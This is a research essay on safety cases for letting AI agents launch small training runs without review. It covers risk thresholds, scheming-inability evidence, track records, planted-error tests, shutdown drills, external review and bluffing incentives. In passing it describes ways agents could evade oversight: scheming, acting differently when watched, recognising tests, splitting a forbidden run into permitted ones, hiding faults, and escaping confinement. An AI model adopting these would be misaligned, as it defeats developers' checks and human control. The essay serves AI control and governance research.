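Suppose a developer wants its agents to launch training runs on up to 64 chips for up to 24 hours without a researcher's approval. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, the largest such run would take about 3 × 10^21 operations, which is too small to need permission under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

The developer first has to set an acceptable risk of a serious incident, meaning a run that escapes its confined environment, takes unauthorized computing power, or passes an untested model to other teams. If skipping the review saves $100 of a researcher's time and a serious incident costs $1 million, the limit is 100/1,000,000, or 0.01% per run. The main claim is then that, over the next three months, fewer than one in 10,000 unreviewed launches by this version of the agent will cause a serious incident.

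| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Agents seldom request a harmful run | Ability tests, the record under review, side-by-side trials with researchers | Agents behave differently when nobody reviews them |
| Automated checks stop most harmful requests | Planted errors | Real errors don't resemble the planted ones |
| A harmful run stays confined, and staff can undo it | Attacks on the confined environment, shutdown drills | Another team has already used the resulting model |
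| All this stays true for three months | A fixed agent version with fixed tools and permissions | The company changes the model or its uses |

A serious incident would require a harmful request, a failed check and a failure of confinement. That protects the company only if a single cause can't produce all three, so the case should also show that the agents did not write or modify the checks. The case would state that it does not cover larger runs, including a large run that an agent splits into many small ones.

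### What critics of AI safety cases want

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method behind it. AI safety cases usually address whether tests have found anything wrong with a finished model. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and testing whether a propeller survives a bird strike is only one step. A safety case written after the important decisions can become "paper safety", a formality that confirms them.

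Feakins and colleagues want developers to list the hazards before building a system and keep the list up to date until they retire it. Developers should remove each hazard if they can, or else reduce it, and a named person should accept whatever risk remains. British practice is to reduce a risk until the effort of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. Feakins and colleagues also want an explicit argument linking each claim to its evidence. They criticise an AI example that gives evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no reasoning to connect the two.

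Under their approach, engineers could build the launch tool for small training runs so that it cannot assign more than 64 chips. The developer would then not need to prove that agents never ask for more. Someone accountable would also have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced a model's rate of *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. A rate of 1% would mean 300 cases in 30,000 launches, though the rate in ordinary work may be much lower.

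Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. This is a real danger under a default-off rule, because a developer who needs permission will tend to argue for getting it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development. A judge could also ask a separate team to write the strongest case against expanding the AI's autonomy.

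Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case no longer shows that the people behind it understand the system, because a company can now have AI produce a coherent document that none of its staff understands. An agent could draft the argument for expanding its own permissions. They propose that whoever makes the decision should show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what the system will do, challenge the case and revise it. For example, an official approving small training runs might have to predict what the checks would do if an agent divided one forbidden run into ten permitted ones. Barrett and colleagues have devised such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

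### Tests of what agents cannot do

A developer can argue that its agents are incapable of the dangerous behavior. Google DeepMind made this argument in 2025 about scheming by its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It claimed that to cause severe harm, the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and an awareness of its own situation, and that it lacked at least one.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by a team of six led by Stephen Barrett, who spent about four person-months on it and had little contact with the company. The review found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities needed for scheming in real use. It also found that DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best. The reviewers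 applied the standard for a deployment decision, although DeepMind may have intended the case only as research.

The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 an erroneous software release at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases a single change reached a powerful system and ordinary checks failed, though nobody was hiding anything. DeepMind had assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled saboteurs, so its argument about inability also depended on oversight. Barrett and colleagues dropped that assumption when they reused DeepMind's case for a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI coding agent.

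Evidence of inability also goes out of date quickly. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage, partly because it often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR agreed, though it thought an expensive setup, such as a vote among 1,000 attempts, might make the model reliable on some hour-long software tasks. In 2026, according to Anthropic, METR found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the most its tasks could measure. The two measures differ, but nobody could make the 2025 argument about the newer model. Companies are also trying to build some of the abilities these tests measure, such as situational awareness, because they make an agent more useful.

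### A clean record under review

Suppose researchers have approved 10,000 small training runs requested by agents, and none led to a serious incident. By the 3/n rule, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of serious incidents is below 0.03% per run. If agents then launch 30,000 runs without review, a rate of 0.03% would mean about nine serious incidents. At the assumed prices, those would cost $9 million, while skipping the reviews would save $3 million. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 runs without a serious incident.

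At 200 launches a day, that would take 150 days, and the developer would probably have replaced the agent by then. A new model may behave much like the old one, but nobody knows how closely. If a regulator counted ten old runs as one new one, 10,000 clean runs by the old model would support a limit of only 0.3% for its successor. A developer can instead specify in advance which later models a case covers. METR accepted that Anthropic's 2025 case for Opus 4 also covered Opus 4.1, but relied partly on unpublished details of how the two models differed.

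The record may also make the agents look safer than they are. If researchers approved the 10,000 requests but rejected 40 others as dangerous, agents working without review would have launched those 40 runs too, a rate of about 0.4%. The developer should therefore count dangerous requests as well as incidents. If staff notice only half of all incidents, the 0.03% limit doubles. And if the 10,000 requests were near copies of 100 basic designs, the record may provide little more evidence than 100 trials, which would raise the limit to about 3%.

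Agents may also behave differently under review. METR (2026) thought that Opus 4.6's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. Ordinary work is better evidence than a staged test in this respect, but an agent may still behave differently if it knows that a researcher reads every request. The developer could reduce this effect by reviewing a random tenth of the requests without telling the agents which ones. With 30,000 launches, the developer would review 3,000 requests and, if all were harmless, could put an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of harmful requests.

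### Agents propose, people decide

In a side-by-side trial, an agent proposes a decision, a person makes the real one, and a judge compares them. *The Capitalist's Conscience*, by saanyaojha, describes a related test at Anthropic. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had gone somewhat off course, and asked Claude models what they would do next. A judge preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

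The choice of moments favoured the model because the person had already made a poor decision in each. The judge was also a Claude model. With only 129 cases, the 64% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

A trial for launching training runs would need a fairer design. The researcher would decide before seeing the agent's proposal, and judges who did not know whose decision was whose would evaluate the disagreements. If the researcher and the agent agreed on 99% of 10,000 requests, the judges would have 100 disagreements to examine closely. These would show whether the agent's judgement was generally good, but they would provide little evidence about rare disasters, because an agent that usually chooses better experiments than a person might still make a terrible choice once in 10,000 requests.

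### Planted errors and shutdown drills

The developer can also mix faulty requests in with real ones and count how many the automated checks stop. If the checks stop all 300 of the faulty requests planted, the developer can be 95% confident that the checks would miss fewer than 1% of faulty requests of that kind.

Testing the checks with planted errors can help the case more than a longer record. Suppose researchers found no dangerous requests in the first 10,000, so that at most 0.03% of requests are harmful. The checks then need to stop only two-thirds of harmful requests to bring the incident rate down to 0.01%. But staff can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, while an agent trying to cause harm would look for one that the checks miss. If the checks missed half of the harmful requests, the incident rate could be as high as 0.015%, which is over the limit.

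Developers should test human reviewers in the same way. DeepMind's reviewers pointed out that people trust automated output too readily, tire of alerts and work under time pressure, and that agents may produce more than anyone can read. If researchers catch 30% of planted errors and automated checks catch 90%, replacing the researchers with the checks would make launches safer. A default-off rule that treated human review as safe without testing it would block that improvement.

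Staff can test whether a step is reversible by running a drill in which they withdraw the permission, stop every run, and trace every model the runs produced. Drills matter because emergency systems can fail, as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September 2026. OpenAI's staff then had to cancel the run by hand, which took them more than three times as long as Knight Capital took to lose its money.

Barrett and colleagues identified three timing problems in their robotics example. The company might respond too slowly after detecting a fault, the agent's abilities might grow during the period the case covered, and faulty code might already be in products that customers had bought. For training runs, the equivalent of a sold product is a model that another team has copied or used to train its own. The developer could prevent this by isolating every new model until a person has checked it. The developer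 could not use a drill to prove that it could recover an escaped model.

### Reviewers with real access

An outside reviewer can find weaknesses that the developer has overlooked or would rather not mention. DeepMind's reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether DeepMind had assessed the model with tools and long-term memory. They also had to define severe harm themselves because DeepMind had not.

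METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. It interviewed key employees and had the company complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected to rely on. It also asked whether any employee had raised a whistleblowing complaint about the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had improved its safety case by dealing with some of them.

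Even well-informed reviewers need to know that the model they test is the one the company uses. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest running tests on secure hardware that can confirm this without exposing the model to the testers. They warn that existing chips may not be secure against governments and that testing methods are still immature.

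Reviewers also need the power to refuse. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts for a hypothetical US government project to build highly capable AI. Congress would give the board authority over decisions to train new models or expand systems' permissions, and the project would need an affirmative safety case to pass each checkpoint. A separate team would estimate the risk, so that the people responsible for reducing it did not also measure it. Private companies could separate these roles now, but they would have to give up the final say to create a board with equivalent power.

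### When it pays to test a bad product

A developer may know more about its agents than the judge does, and may apply even if it suspects they are unsafe. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, examine this problem using medicines. In their example, a company knows that its drug does not work, and a trial costs $10 million and gives a useless drug a 5% chance of passing. If approval would earn $100 million, the trial brings in $5 million on average, so the company loses $5 million by running it. If approval would earn $1 billion, the trial brings in $50 million on average and the company gains $40 million. Testing a bad product pays whenever

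false-pass rate × profit from approval > cost of testing

The false-pass rate therefore affects which products companies submit. Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every drug that works, every company applies, and a working drug has an 80% chance of passing. On average, one of the 20 useless drugs is approved for every 0.8 working drugs, so about 56% of approved drugs are useless. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) likewise finds that the share of false approvals depends on applicants' incentives and private information.

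The US requirement for two successful trials works well by this measure. A useless drug passes both about 0.06% of the time, so if testing costs $50 million, bluffing pays only if approval would earn more than $80 billion. Bates and colleagues also consider a much looser rule that accepts one success in two trials. Under that rule, bluffing pays if approval would earn more than about $1 billion, which some drugs do. If useless drugs passed 28% of the time, the threshold that Isakov and colleagues calculated for pancreatic cancer, bluffing would pay above about $180 million. Their calculation did not allow for the extra useless drugs that companies would then submit.

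Tests of AI agents are likely to be much cheaper than clinical trials, which makes it easier for developers to bluff by submitting unsafe agents. Suppose permission for unreviewed training runs is worth $20 million to a developer, testing costs $500,000, and an unsafe agent has a 5% chance of passing. A developer with an unsafe agent would then gain $500,000 on average by applying. To remove that gain, the judge would have to cut the unsafe agent's chance of passing to 2.5%.

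Repeated attempts make the problem worse. A developer that kept testing until it passed would need about 20 attempts on average, spend $10 million, and still make $10 million. The judge should therefore require the developer to register every test beforehand and report every result. A penalty for failing would also help. In this example, a fine of about $530,000 would be enough to make a single bluff unprofitable.

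The model assumes that the company knows its product is bad. AI developers may not know whether their agents are unsafe, or may be too optimistic. They would also bear part of the damage from unsafe agents. Uncertainty makes bluffing less common, but it doesn't make a weak test better at detecting unsafe agents.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the model to permission that grows in stages. It uses a running score of the evidence against the hypothesis that the product is bad. The score starts at 1, and if the product is bad, the chance that the score ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*. A reward worth *r* at that level is therefore worth at most *r*/*a* on average to a developer with a bad product. If these averages, added up over all the rewards, are no more than the cost of entry, such a developer can't expect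 to profit, whenever it decides to stop.

For agents, the score could treat a serious fault in one request per 1,000 as unacceptable. One suitable formula raises the score by about 0.09% after each harmless request and divides it by ten after each serious fault. With a testing cost of $500,000, the stages might be:

| Score | Harmless requests needed, if there are no faults | New permission | Value to the developer | Most it is worth to a bluffer |
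|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 2,560 | Runs on up to 8 chips | $2 million | $200,000 |
| 100 | About 5,110 | Runs on up to 64 chips | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | About 7,670 | Runs on up to 256 chips | $200 million | $200,000 |

The last column adds up to $500,000, so a developer with unsafe agents can't expect to profit. One serious fault offsets about 2,560 harmless requests, which gives the developer a strong reason to find faults before applying but also a reason to hide them afterwards. The judge must know roughly what each permission is worth, or bluffing may be profitable. The calculation also assumes that the product stays the same, so each new model's score would have to start again at 1 unless the judge had good grounds for carrying over some of the old score.

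### Which expansions could pass now

Developers could meet the burden of proof today for some expansions, but not for others.

| Expansion | Most useful evidence | Main gap | Can a developer meet the burden now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing failing tests in code that staff can easily restore | A long record, planted errors | Repairs that hide a fault | Yes |
| Launching small, confined training runs | Record, planted errors, shutdown drills | New models and unforeseen faults | Probably, for one agent version and a few months |
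| Adding unread code to systems that train or monitor models | Planted errors | Faults that an agent hides deliberately | Only for code that cannot affect the checks |
| Launching large training runs | Side-by-side trials | Too few runs | No |
| Choosing a successor's training data and rewards | Side-by-side trials | Late effects that are hard to undo | No |

A developer could realistically make the case for AI autonomy over small training runs. It can collect thousands of requests quickly, limit the damage a run can do by design, and isolate the resulting models, and these kinds of evidence support one another. The developer would still have to begin with smaller runs and accept that permission lapses when it replaces the agent.

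Large runs are too rare for a track record to prove that an AI can launch them safely. A company that launched five a month would need 50 years to complete the 3,000 clean runs that show a failure rate below 0.1%. Refusing permission also causes little delay, because a researcher's review takes a few days at most, while the run may occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

Letting AI agents choose what a successor model learns is the hardest form of autonomy to justify. The developer sees the effects of a choice only after training and testing the new model, so each generation produces very few results. A subtle distortion might not appear until the successor has helped train the next model. Developers could let agents propose data and rewards, keep the decisions with researchers, and record each disagreement and how it turned out.
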